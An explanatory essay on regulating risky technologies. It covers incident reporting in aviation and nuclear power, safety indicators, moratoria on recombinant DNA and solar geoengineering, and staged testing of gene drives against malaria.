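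The FAA then set up a national system for reporting such mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the system to NASA. Wei and Heim (2026) looked at nine industries for lessons on reporting AI incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they call the NASA system the gold standard for voluntary reporting and say it is trusted because NASA does not regulate airlines.

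| | Confidential aviation reports | Compulsory aviation reports | Compulsory nuclear reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | The aircraft's operator | The plant's operator |
| What they report | Anything they consider unsafe | Accidents and a list of serious incidents | Complicated shutdowns, safety-system failures and other listed events |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations | None for reporting | None for reporting, and the reports are public |
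| Who analyses | NASA | National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but does not regulate | NRC |

The protection in the first column does not cover crimes or accidents, and pilots have to file a report within ten days to avoid a penalty.

Confidential reports are best for discovering how things go wrong, including errors known only to the person who made them. They are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. Reports of confusing radio calls could rise because there is more confusion or because a pilots' magazine ran an article about the problem. Compulsory reports are better for counting because the law specifies what operators must report, although those rules can change. Operators have reason to describe events in the mildest terms the rules allow, so the regulator also needs inspectors.

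One reporting system can rarely both support learning and hold companies to account. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary scheme stops working if people fear their reports will lead to fines, and they suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FAA runs separate systems on a large scale. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

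Even a voluntary count can be fairly complete if it draws on several overlapping sources. The same version cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Mechanics can also usually confirm a bird collision after landing from a dent or some feathers.

### Pilots' drone sightings

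A drone that passes an aircraft without touching it leaves no physical evidence. The pilot sees a small object for a second or two, often while busy landing, and has to judge its size and distance with nothing nearby for comparison. In April 2016 a British Airways pilot reported that a drone had hit his aircraft on its approach to Heathrow. Engineers found no damage, and a government minister later said the object might have been a plastic bag.

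In 2015, two groups counted near misses in largely the same set of American drone sightings and got very different results. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobby flyers, counted only reports that explicitly described a near miss and found 27 among 764, or about 4%. The Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College counted any report that put the drone dangerously close, usually within 500 feet, and found 327 among 921, or 36%. The Academy had an interest in a low number, but its definition was not absurd. The Center's count relied on distances that pilots had only guessed.

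Neither share is a reliable measure of danger. Some of the reported objects were probably birds or balloons, and pilots must have missed many small drones. The number of reports can also rise because there are more drones, because drone flyers have become more careless, or because news stories have made pilots look out for drones, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each.

A report is much stronger evidence when others independently confirm it. The NRC keeps a log of drones that people report near nuclear sites. In February 2026, a contractor at Three Mile Island reported one flying low over the island for four or five minutes, but neither the site's guards nor the state police saw it. In March, staff at the Byron plant in Illinois reported a drone, and about an hour later guards and local police identified two more. Each entry counts as one incident in the log, but only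 the second is good evidence that drones were there.

### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a number that a regulator tracks because it should change before the accident rate does. Regulators can use four tests to tell useful indicators from numbers that are merely available.

1. *It has a known link to harm.* For a broken generator, an engineer can write out the remaining steps to a damaged core and estimate each one. For a drone sighting, the missing steps include whether there was a drone at all.
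2. *The events are frequent enough to count.* Significant nuclear precursors are so rare that a year with none is little evidence of anything. Lesser precursors are more frequent, but each one carries less risk, so the regulator should weight them by probability instead of just counting them.
3. *People cannot easily improve the number without improving safety.* If a manager's bonus depends on having few incident reports, the cheapest way to earn it is to stop writing them. Honest changes in method can also move a number. Reyes found that minor precursors had become more common in the early 2000s, but attributed 20 of them to wider and better analysis and only three to an actual event, the great blackout of August 2003.
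4. *A particular level triggers a particular action.* The NRC sorts reactors into five performance categories, and a reactor that falls into the second gets extra inspections. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reported that five of the country's 95 reactors were in that category for 2025.

The fourth test is easy to neglect before there have been any bad results. For example, nobody had agreed in advance what a high estimate from the 1982 study would mean, so reviewers spent more than a year debating whether to believe the one it produced.

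For commercial drones, the number of times operators lose control per 1,000 flight hours would be a better indicator than sightings. Losing control is an early step towards a crash, and a drone can automatically log both these incidents and its flight hours. Inspectors could compare the logs with repair bills and insurance claims to catch operators who leave incidents out. If the regulator wanted no more than one loss of control per 1,000 hours, it could announce in advance that any fleet with eight in its first 3,000 hours must stop flying over people until it finds the cause. A fleet that just met the standard would average three in 3,000 hours and have only about a 1% chance of reaching eight.

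## When to impose a moratorium, and how to end one

An operator can ground a fleet of drones that lose control too often and look for the cause. But if a technology could do permanent harm, a regulator may want to stop it before anyone uses it. A moratorium differs from a ban in having an end date or a condition for lifting it.

The main reason to start with a moratorium is that wrongly allowing a technology can be harder to correct than wrongly holding it back. If a technology turns out to be safe, regulators can allow it later, though the public will have lost a few years of its benefits. But if they allow a harmful technology that spreads or persists, the harm may be impossible to reverse. A moratorium also gives researchers time to find out whether the technology is safe.

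But a moratorium can also lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so if a gene drive could end it, each year of delay would mean a great many deaths, although nobody could identify the people an earlier release would have saved. A moratorium can also last indefinitely if it covers the experiments that would show whether the technology is safe, because the regulator will never get the evidence it needs to lift it.

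### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a technology would save 100 lives a year for 20 years, until something better replaced it. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and would instead kill 500 people a year.

If the regulator could withdraw a faulty technology after one year, starting now would save, on average,

0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 1,750 lives

If nobody could withdraw it, the deaths would continue for all 20 years:

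0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 800 lives

Now suppose the regulator waits two years, and research in that time is certain to reveal any fault. Only a sound technology goes ahead, with 18 years left to run:

0.9 × 1,800 = 1,620 lives

The last column below shows what happens if the research reveals nothing and the regulator goes ahead anyway.

| | Start now | Wait two years, research reveals any fault | Wait two years, research reveals nothing |
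|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can withdraw it after a year | 1,750 | 1,620 | 1,570 |
| Nobody can withdraw it | 800 | 1,620 | 720 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm is irreversible and the research is informative. When the harm is irreversible, a two-year wait is worthwhile even if the research has only slightly more than about a 9% chance of catching a fault. If the research is certain to work but slow, the regulator should wait up to 11 years for it when the harm is irreversible, and less than seven months when the harm is reversible.

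If research can reveal nothing, the regulator has to choose between using the technology now and never using it. If a fault would be irreversible, never using the technology is better once the chance of a fault exceeds one in six. A regulator without an accident record does not know that chance. The calculation also treats all lives as interchangeable, even though the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

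### The precautionary principle

Officials who want to stop a technology before it has done any harm often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a weak version, under which they should not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection against damage that might be serious or irreversible. This version lets regulators act early but does not require them to stop the technology, and few people object to it.

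The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Taken literally, that would block every new technology until its developers had shown it to be safe, and the developers of an untried technology have no safety record to offer as evidence.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, including the precaution itself. In the example above, the principle rules out using the irreversible technology, which might kill 10,000 people, and also rules out blocking it, which would probably leave 2,000 people to die. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers it would remove.

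In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a regulator should state how much harm, and how much evidence of it, triggers the principle, and then apply the same test to the precaution. Suppose the principle covers only irreversible harms that could kill more than 5,000 people. If using the technology now meets that threshold and waiting two years does not, the principle favors waiting. This answers the charge of paralysis, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. The test also does not help when every option threatens a catastrophe, as supporters of solar geoengineering believe is the case in a rapidly warming world. Sunstein's position is fairly similar to Steel's, since he accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

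### Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that ended

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonized people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found a simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to make this "recombinant" DNA.

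In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They knew of no accident, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They inferred the risk from the known facts that gut bacteria spread between people and swap genes with one another. They also proposed an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next, so the moratorium had an expected end from the start. As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the moratorium.

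About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Researchers had learned little about the size of the hazard in the seven months since the letter, but they now had a plausible way to limit the consequences of an escape. The biologist Sydney Brenner urged them to work with bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A rocket's flight safety system similarly limits the harm from a failed launch. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, should still wait.

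The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined three grades of host bacteria and four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, which had airlocks and sealed cabinets. In the middle grade of bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. By the rule of three, a test of 300 million cells with no survivors would show this, and less than a millilitre of dense culture holds that many. Experiments with random fragments of human or monkey DNA required weakened bacteria and one of the two strictest levels of laboratory. The NIH had few measurements, so it based these rankings mostly on expert judgement about which DNA was most likely to harm people.

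Researchers gathered better evidence over the next three years. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and usually stopped excreting it within days. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic, no matter what DNA it received. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would rarely make a working protein from those genes.

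The NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test, putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA. The signers of the 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer experiments of this kind, but the guidelines allowed Rowe and Martin to do theirs in a P4 laboratory.

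The NIH relaxed many requirements in January 1979, allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest containment level a year later, and in 1982 replaced its remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. The evidence of safety was good for K-12 and weaker for other microbes. Neither that evidence nor any experiment practical at the time could rule out a small rise in a slow-developing disease such as cancer.

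The delay seems to have done little harm. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England, because the American rules required P4 containment. A rival group avoided the restriction by synthesizing the gene chemically, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982.

The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. Most of the people deciding whether the work was safe also wanted to do it, and residents near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. It appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to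 hear both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from outside review than many of them thought.

### Solar geoengineering: a stop without an exit

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, adopted what many people call a moratorium on geoengineering. According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, however, the parties only invited governments to "consider the guidance", under which no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and the risks have been properly considered. The guidance applies only while the world lacks effective global regulation, and it exempts small scientific studies in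 a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and thoroughly assess the environmental effects beforehand.

Nobody has said what would count as an adequate basis, or whether a balloon 20 kilometres up is a controlled setting. In 2012 the parties noted that they had no common understanding of which body should regulate geoengineering. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), found that criteria for judging experiments were still missing and that only ocean fertilization had binding, detailed international rules. The parties have reaffirmed the guidance several times, but the Convention on Biological Diversity recorded that very few governments had replied when asked what they had done about it. Hassan (2024) reports in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* that the parties reaffirmed it again in 2024. The campaign group ETC Group (2024) considers that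 decision stronger than the original because it urges governments to implement the guidance.

The best-known attempt to use the research exception failed for other reasons. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and fly back through the plume to measure it, according to Greenlaunch. The largest release would have weighed about one seven-billionth as much as the sulphur dioxide from Mount Pinatubo. In 2021 the team tried to arrange a first flight in northern Sweden that would release nothing. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected to the project and to the lack of consultation, and the flight did not go ahead. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that Harvard dropped the experiment in 2024 after years of controversy over governance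 and consent.

A much less careful project went ahead in 2022, when the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking the Mexican government. In January 2023 the government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company now launches from the United States and sells "Cooling Credits" to pay for the launches. According to Just Security, no single American law covers solar geoengineering, and federal agencies have only limited authority over experiments.

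Florida prohibits releasing anything into the air "for the express purpose" of changing the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. Tennessee and Louisiana also have bans, and legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the latest session, one of which passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). The Federation, which supports research, blames many of the bills on the false belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. These laws are bans rather than moratoria because they don't specify what evidence would end them.

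The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which academics launched in 2022, is also meant to be permanent. Countries that joined would refuse public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and deployment, and would oppose the technology in international institutions. Its supporters argue that today's institutions cannot govern a planetary intervention fairly, an objection that better data on particles could not remove.

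By late 2026 private companies had moved ahead of the rules. Stardust, which is based in Israel and registered in Delaware, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell the system to governments. Young reports that it has also hired a Washington lobbying firm. In April the company released a voluntary safety code (Hiar 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Stardust says it would allow the technology to be used only if a government decided that it was safe and necessary. In May it revealed that its particles are silica spheres half a micron across. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* reported that scientists had previously had to sign nondisclosure agreements to study them.

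Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) notes that countries have proposed two resolutions on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Interest among American and European policymakers is growing mostly in private, a former UN official says in Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026), while the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has supported state bans on research.

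### Should scientists test particles outdoors?

In November 2026 the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues made a sharper case against field research, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They argued that precaution normally means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For solar geoengineering, they say, only full-scale use could provide that evidence, and by then people and ecosystems would be living with the results. This corresponds to the column in the worked example where waiting reveals nothing and the group chooses never to use the technology. The scholars add that solar geoengineering would make it easier to keep burning fossil fuels, and that later generations would depend on a programme they could not safely stop.

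Much of this is right. For some regions, climate models differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall, and Lazard attributes part of the uncertainty to natural variation that research will not remove. Even Reflective, which favours experiments, would check for unexpected effects only after the cooling had begun.

A small test that cannot show the technology to be safe might still show that it is unsafe or does not work. Scientists could measure how quickly particles clump together, how fast they fall and how they react with ozone. These tests would pose almost no risk to anyone, and a bad result on any of them would count against using those particles. Opponents can reply that developers will change the particle after a bad result. Stardust is already doing something similar by presenting its silica as a way to avoid the known harms of sulphuric acid.

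Supporters also argue that a lack of research would not stop a government from acting. The Ghanaian scientist Portia Adade Williams told the workshop that Hiar covered that if President Trump decided to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment". It would take longer than that, because existing aircraft could not carry the necessary load high enough. But a government facing a run of lethal heatwaves might go ahead knowing very little, and earlier research could reveal which materials or methods to avoid. This is probably the best argument for field research, and it supports measuring what particles do, because the results would make a reckless programme less likely to go badly wrong. It does not justify building the aircraft to spread them, since that would make such a programme easier to start.

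A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but described continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues criticize the paper for treating a political problem as a gap in knowledge.

Some of the people making these arguments have money at stake. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for countries to police a shared programme. Instruments would measure the particles' mass, height, location and size, from which countries could calculate how much sunlight was reflected and check whether it stayed within an agreed range. Chemical tags in each particle would identify the factory that made it. Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, including Amyad Spector, who co-founded it. In December, Kushnir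 and the same co-authors made a similar case in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026).

The proposal depends on engineered particles, which Stardust wants to sell, instead of sulphur dioxide, which is cheap and widely available. The physics may still be right, and the four authors call deployment premature, but someone without a stake in the answer should check whether countries could monitor sulphate well enough. Legal Planet's *Should private firms be involved in cooling the planet* (2025) raises the wider concern that private interests could bias research into whether the technology is safe and effective. The measurements would in any case show only whether countries were keeping to the agreed amount. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that working out how reflected sunlight affects the climate depends increasingly on models.

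Opponents have commitments too, although not financial ones that are apparent. Aarti Gupta, one of Wewerinke-Singh's co-authors, helped propose the non-use agreement in 2022.

### The parts of a workable moratorium

| | Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Biodiversity treaty, 2010 | Florida's ban | Proposed non-use agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two kinds of experiment | Large-scale geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Releases meant to change weather, climate or sunlight | Public funding, outdoor tests, patents, deployment |
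| Permitted research | All other experiments | Small studies in a "controlled setting" | Work that releases nothing | General climate research |
| Exit test | Decision at a meeting in early 1975 | An "adequate scientific basis" | None | None |
| Who decides | Scientists, then the NIH | The treaty's parties | State legislature | Member governments |
| Enforcement | Peer pressure, then research grants | None | Criminal penalties | National laws |

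A moratorium should define the activity it stops by something an inspector can measure. The company Stardust has released white smoke outdoors and calls this a check of its measuring equipment. SRM360's *Stardust* lists the release as an outdoor geoengineering experiment, because the company seems to have intended it to advance deployment. A limit on the mass of particles that anyone may release above a certain height would avoid disputes over intention. Near the ground, the rule may have to consider intention, because otherwise it would also cover the smoke released at air shows.

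**Permitted research.** The exception has to allow any experiments that could satisfy the exit test. Some of these release nothing into the atmosphere. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes a British-funded project in which a balloon will carry mineral dust into the stratosphere in a box, expose it for up to a few weeks and bring it back for analysis. That could show how the dust ages, but not how a plume spreads. An exception for releases of up to 10 kilograms, with an independent assessment beforehand and publication of all results, would have allowed SCoPEx while still prohibiting deployment.

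A moratorium should include an exit test that specifies which results would loosen it and which would make it permanent. For stratospheric particles, the first test might be whether measured ozone reactions and particle sizes match the models within a margin that scientists agreed on beforehand. Passing would justify a somewhat larger experiment, but not a programme to cool the planet. If no obtainable evidence could satisfy the test, the moratorium is a ban, and its drafters should defend it as one.

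A deadline also helps, because it forces a decision. In July 2026 New York stopped the construction of large data centres for up to a year while it writes rules for them (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). If the deadline passes without a decision, the moratorium can lapse if the harm is reversible, but should continue until somebody votes to lift it if the harm is irreversible. That vote should be compulsory, so that the moratorium does not last merely because nobody discussed it.

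Researchers and companies should supply the evidence on whether to lift a moratorium, but people who neither do the work nor profit from it should judge that evidence, as Cambridge's residents did. Choosing who decides is harder when a technology affects every country. If lifting a moratorium requires consensus, one government can keep it in place forever, and if a few powerful countries can lift it alone, the rest have little protection. Requiring a large majority that includes countries from every region might be a reasonable compromise, though no treaty body has agreed to anything like it for geoengineering.

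The NIH could enforce its guidelines on laboratories that needed its money, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. The same approach would not work on Stardust, which has private investors. Large-scale cooling would need a fleet of special aircraft, which aviation regulators could refuse to certify or let fly. Satellites would detect a thick layer of particles, whoever released it. A few kilograms released from a balloon would escape notice, so anyone running a small test should have to disclose it.

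In October 2026, after a cloud-seeding company surprised residents with its tests, the Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska began requiring anyone who plans to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and get a permit, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) presents the law as a model for other governments, but says it may need a clearer standard for deciding who gets a permit.

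## Staged testing of gene drives, which may be impossible to recall

Staged licensing, the usual alternative to a moratorium, works only if people can stop between stages. But a gene drive could keep spreading after researchers end the trial.

### How a drive copies itself

A mosquito has two copies of most of its genes, one from each parent, and passes on one copy of each at random. If only one copy carries a modification, about half the offspring inherit it. The best-studied gene drives get the modification into nearly all the offspring through a process called homing. In *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, Connolly, Burt and colleagues (2024) describe homing roughly as follows.

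1. Researchers insert the drive at a chosen point on one chromosome. It contains the instructions for a cutting enzyme and for a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to the same point on the partner chromosome.
2. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome.
3. The cell repairs the cut using the first chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly every egg or sperm does too.

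Let p be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the chromosome copies in the population, and let c be the copying rate, the chance that steps 2 and 3 succeed. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share p² of them have two copies of the drive and 2p(1 − p) have one. Those with two pass it to all of their offspring, and those with one pass it to (1 + c)/2 of them:

next frequency = p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + c)/2 = p[1 + c(1 − p)]

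The table uses a copying rate of 0.9, so that a mosquito with one copy passes the drive to 95% of its offspring.

| Generation | Frequency, starting at 1% | Frequency, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 37% | 0.47% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 5.9% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 18 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Starting a gene drive at a hundredth of the frequency delays its spread by only eight generations, less than a year for a malaria mosquito in the tropics. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about its starting frequency.

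A drive can spread even if it harms the mosquitoes that carry it. When the drive is rare, its frequency grows by a factor of about 1 + c, or 1.9, each generation. If carriers have fewer offspring by a fraction s, the factor becomes 1.9 × (1 − s), which stays above 1 until s reaches 47%.

The basic model leaves out distance, resistance and harm to carriers, so a real drive would spread more slowly. But a field trial that releases only a few mosquitoes could still eventually affect a very large area.

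### Cage trials and resistance

Some gene drives are meant to reduce mosquito numbers, and others to make mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria. Researchers in Tanzania are working on the second kind, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

The best-known cage trial tested the first kind. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported on a drive that disrupts doublesex, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two disrupted copies cannot bite or lay eggs, while males and most females with one copy can still breed and spread the drive. The researchers introduced it at a frequency of 12.5% in two cages. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried it, and both populations collapsed. The basic model predicts about six generations, so it slightly overestimated the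 speed of spread even in a cage. In 2021 members of the same group got a similar result in indoor cages of nearly five cubic metres, where the populations collapsed within a year.

An earlier drive from the group had failed. It disrupted a different fertility gene and spread quickly for several generations, but in a 25-generation experiment its frequency gradually fell as resistant mosquitoes took over. Resistance can arise when a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which sometimes changes a few letters of the DNA. The guide molecule then no longer recognizes the site. If the gene still works, a female with this mutation can breed normally while others become sterile, so the mutation spreads.

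The doublesex drive cuts at a site that hardly varies between mosquitoes, probably because almost any change there breaks the gene. A mutation that blocks the drive is therefore unlikely to leave a female fertile. The cage trials produced no working resistance, but the cages held only hundreds of mosquitoes at a time. If the enzyme made 10,000 cuts in a trial without producing a working resistant mutation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a wild population with 100 million cuts per generation could produce up to 30,000 such mutations in a single generation, and a few would be enough to defeat the drive. The cage trials are therefore much better evidence that the drive will spread than that it will keep working.

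Resistance to a gene drive mainly threatens the drive's benefits. Resistance might also limit a harmful drive, but a regulator could not rely on that, because nobody can predict when or where it would appear.

### Four stages and their tests

In 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a plan for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) adapted it to gene drives in any species, and WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) updated it. Both have roughly the same stages.

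| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to go further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Tests in small cages, then in larger indoor ones | The modification works and stays stable over generations, and a risk assessment supports going outdoors | National regulator, after the institution's biosafety committee |
| 2. Confined trial | Tests in outdoor cages or small releases at isolated sites | The insects survive, mate and affect wild mosquitoes as expected, without unacceptable harm | National regulator, with ethical approval and local agreement |
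| 3. Staged release | Larger open releases in several places and seasons | Fewer people catch malaria | National regulator, often with the health ministry |
| 4. Use and monitoring | Routine use against malaria | Continued safety and effectiveness | The same authorities |

For trials that measure disease, WHO also wants an independent board to monitor the data and safety.

The National Academies add a preparatory stage in which researchers write down what results would count as success. In their hypothetical example, a drive must reach more than 95% of the target species, reduce its numbers by more than 60%, and show an effect within a year of release. Interbreeding with related species must occur less than 1% of the time over ten generations.

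The limit on interbreeding would be reasonable for an ordinary gene, but it is too loose for a drive. By the rule of three, 300 opportunities to interbreed without a hybrid would show that the rate was below 1%. A drive that crossed into another species once in 1,000 opportunities would meet the limit, and could then spread through that species from very few carriers.

Such crossing is a real possibility in Africa, where the main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles gambiae*, belongs to a group of eight closely related species, some of which interbreed. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a drive built in one species would reach others by crossing, in the laboratory or in the wild. That would help against malaria, because several of the eight species carry it. But at least one, which feeds on animals, is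 not thought to carry malaria, so the regulator needs to decide beforehand which crossings count as success.

WHO also describes a safety standard for leaving the laboratory, under which developers should have good reason to believe that drive mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than wild ones, and no more harm to ecosystems than other methods of mosquito control. The comparison with other methods is sensible in one respect, since insecticides kill many other insects. But a government can stop spraying, while a gene drive may be impossible to recall. A drive that does only as much harm as an insecticide in its first year might still be doing harm twenty years later.

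### Why the first release may be the last decision

WHO accepts that separate stages may not be possible for a self-spreading drive once it leaves the laboratory. Outdoor cages normally belong to the confined stage, but a torn net could let out enough mosquitoes to establish the drive. Where the target species lives nearby, WHO therefore advises regulators to treat an outdoor cage as the first stage of release, and it describes what follows as a continuum of expanding releases. Connolly and colleagues, several of whom develop gene drives, agree that a clear line between the confined stage and later stages is impractical.

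James and colleagues place the major decision at the end of indoor testing instead. They borrow this from biological control, in which governments release foreign insects to eat pests or weeds. Those insects are also supposed to persist and spread, so regulators make a strict safety decision before the first release. This is a good precedent for timing, but the regulator has to make the most important decision before there is any field evidence about the drive.

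If a regulator stopped a gene drive trial after the release, the drive might keep spreading, whereas stopping a drug trial protects the participants from further doses. WHO advises against ending a gene drive trial without cause, because nobody would then observe the longer-term effects.

In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) argue that this kind of worry has gone too far. They work on a University of California project preparing for a trial in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off central Africa. They say critics confuse a small, contained trial with deployment across a continent, and that the trial is the only way to get the evidence everyone wants. For trial sites, they recommend physical islands or isolated patches of habitat on the mainland.

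An island would reduce the risk, but it would give less protection as the drive spread. Suppose that one mosquito a month reaches the mainland alive on a boat or plane, and that each carrier that arrives has a 5% chance of establishing the drive there. When the drive's frequency is 1%, about 2% of the island's mosquitoes carry it, and the chance that it becomes established on the mainland is about 1% a year. Once nearly every mosquito carries it, the chance is 46% a year. A drive that reduced the population would lower these odds, because fewer mosquitoes would be left to travel. Lanzaro and Kormos are right that an island trial is much safer than a mainland one, but a regulator should approve an island trial only if an eventual escape would be tolerable.

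Small trials can also measure a drive's spread more easily than its effect on malaria. Connolly and colleagues point out that researchers could measure spread without a comparison site, because no wild mosquito carries the drive beforehand. To show that the drive reduces malaria, they would want to compare randomly chosen villages that receive it with others that don't. If the drive reached the comparison villages during the trial, the difference between the two groups would shrink and the trial would understate the benefit.

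A second drive could in theory undo the first, but researchers have demonstrated such a reversal drive only in the laboratory. It would restore the original DNA sequence with small changes that prevent further cutting, but the National Academies warn that the cutting enzyme and its guide would remain in the population. The reversal drive would also spread on its own, has no record in the wild, and could not undo the first drive's effects on other species.

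### Designs that fade or need a large release

Developers have several ways to restore a reversible stage of testing. The simplest is to release modified mosquitoes without a drive. The research consortium Target Malaria began by releasing sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes this as a very small release that helped build local capacity for later trials.

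Releasing fertile mosquitoes without a drive provides more information, because their descendants live in the wild for a while. If carriers leave 20% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, the modification's frequency falls by about 90% in ten generations. In the earlier example, a drive's frequency rose from 1% to 99% in the same time.

A split drive goes a step further by putting the enzyme and the guide in different parts of the genome. One part copies itself only in mosquitoes that also carry the other. The second part does not copy itself, so it gradually disappears and the copying ends. A daisy drive is a chain of several parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it disappears first and the others follow in order. WHO cautions that how far a daisy drive spreads depends on the number of parts and on how much mosquitoes move between populations.

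Threshold-dependent drives spread only if they start out common enough. In one design, the offspring of a modified and a wild mosquito do worse than the offspring of two of the same kind, so whichever kind is rarer tends to die out. WHO puts the threshold at 25% or more. Reaching 25% in a population of one million wild mosquitoes would take releasing more than 333,000 modified ones, so a few escapees could not establish the drive. Releasing wild mosquitoes could also reverse the drive. If all the mosquitoes in an area were modified, adding more than three wild ones for each of them would push the modified share below the threshold.

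These designs cost more to use, because a health service would have to breed and release far more mosquitoes, in many cases repeatedly. Following Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct is therefore more expensive here, as Croy said it would be. The extra expense seems justified for a first trial, even if it turns out to be too high for controlling malaria across Africa.

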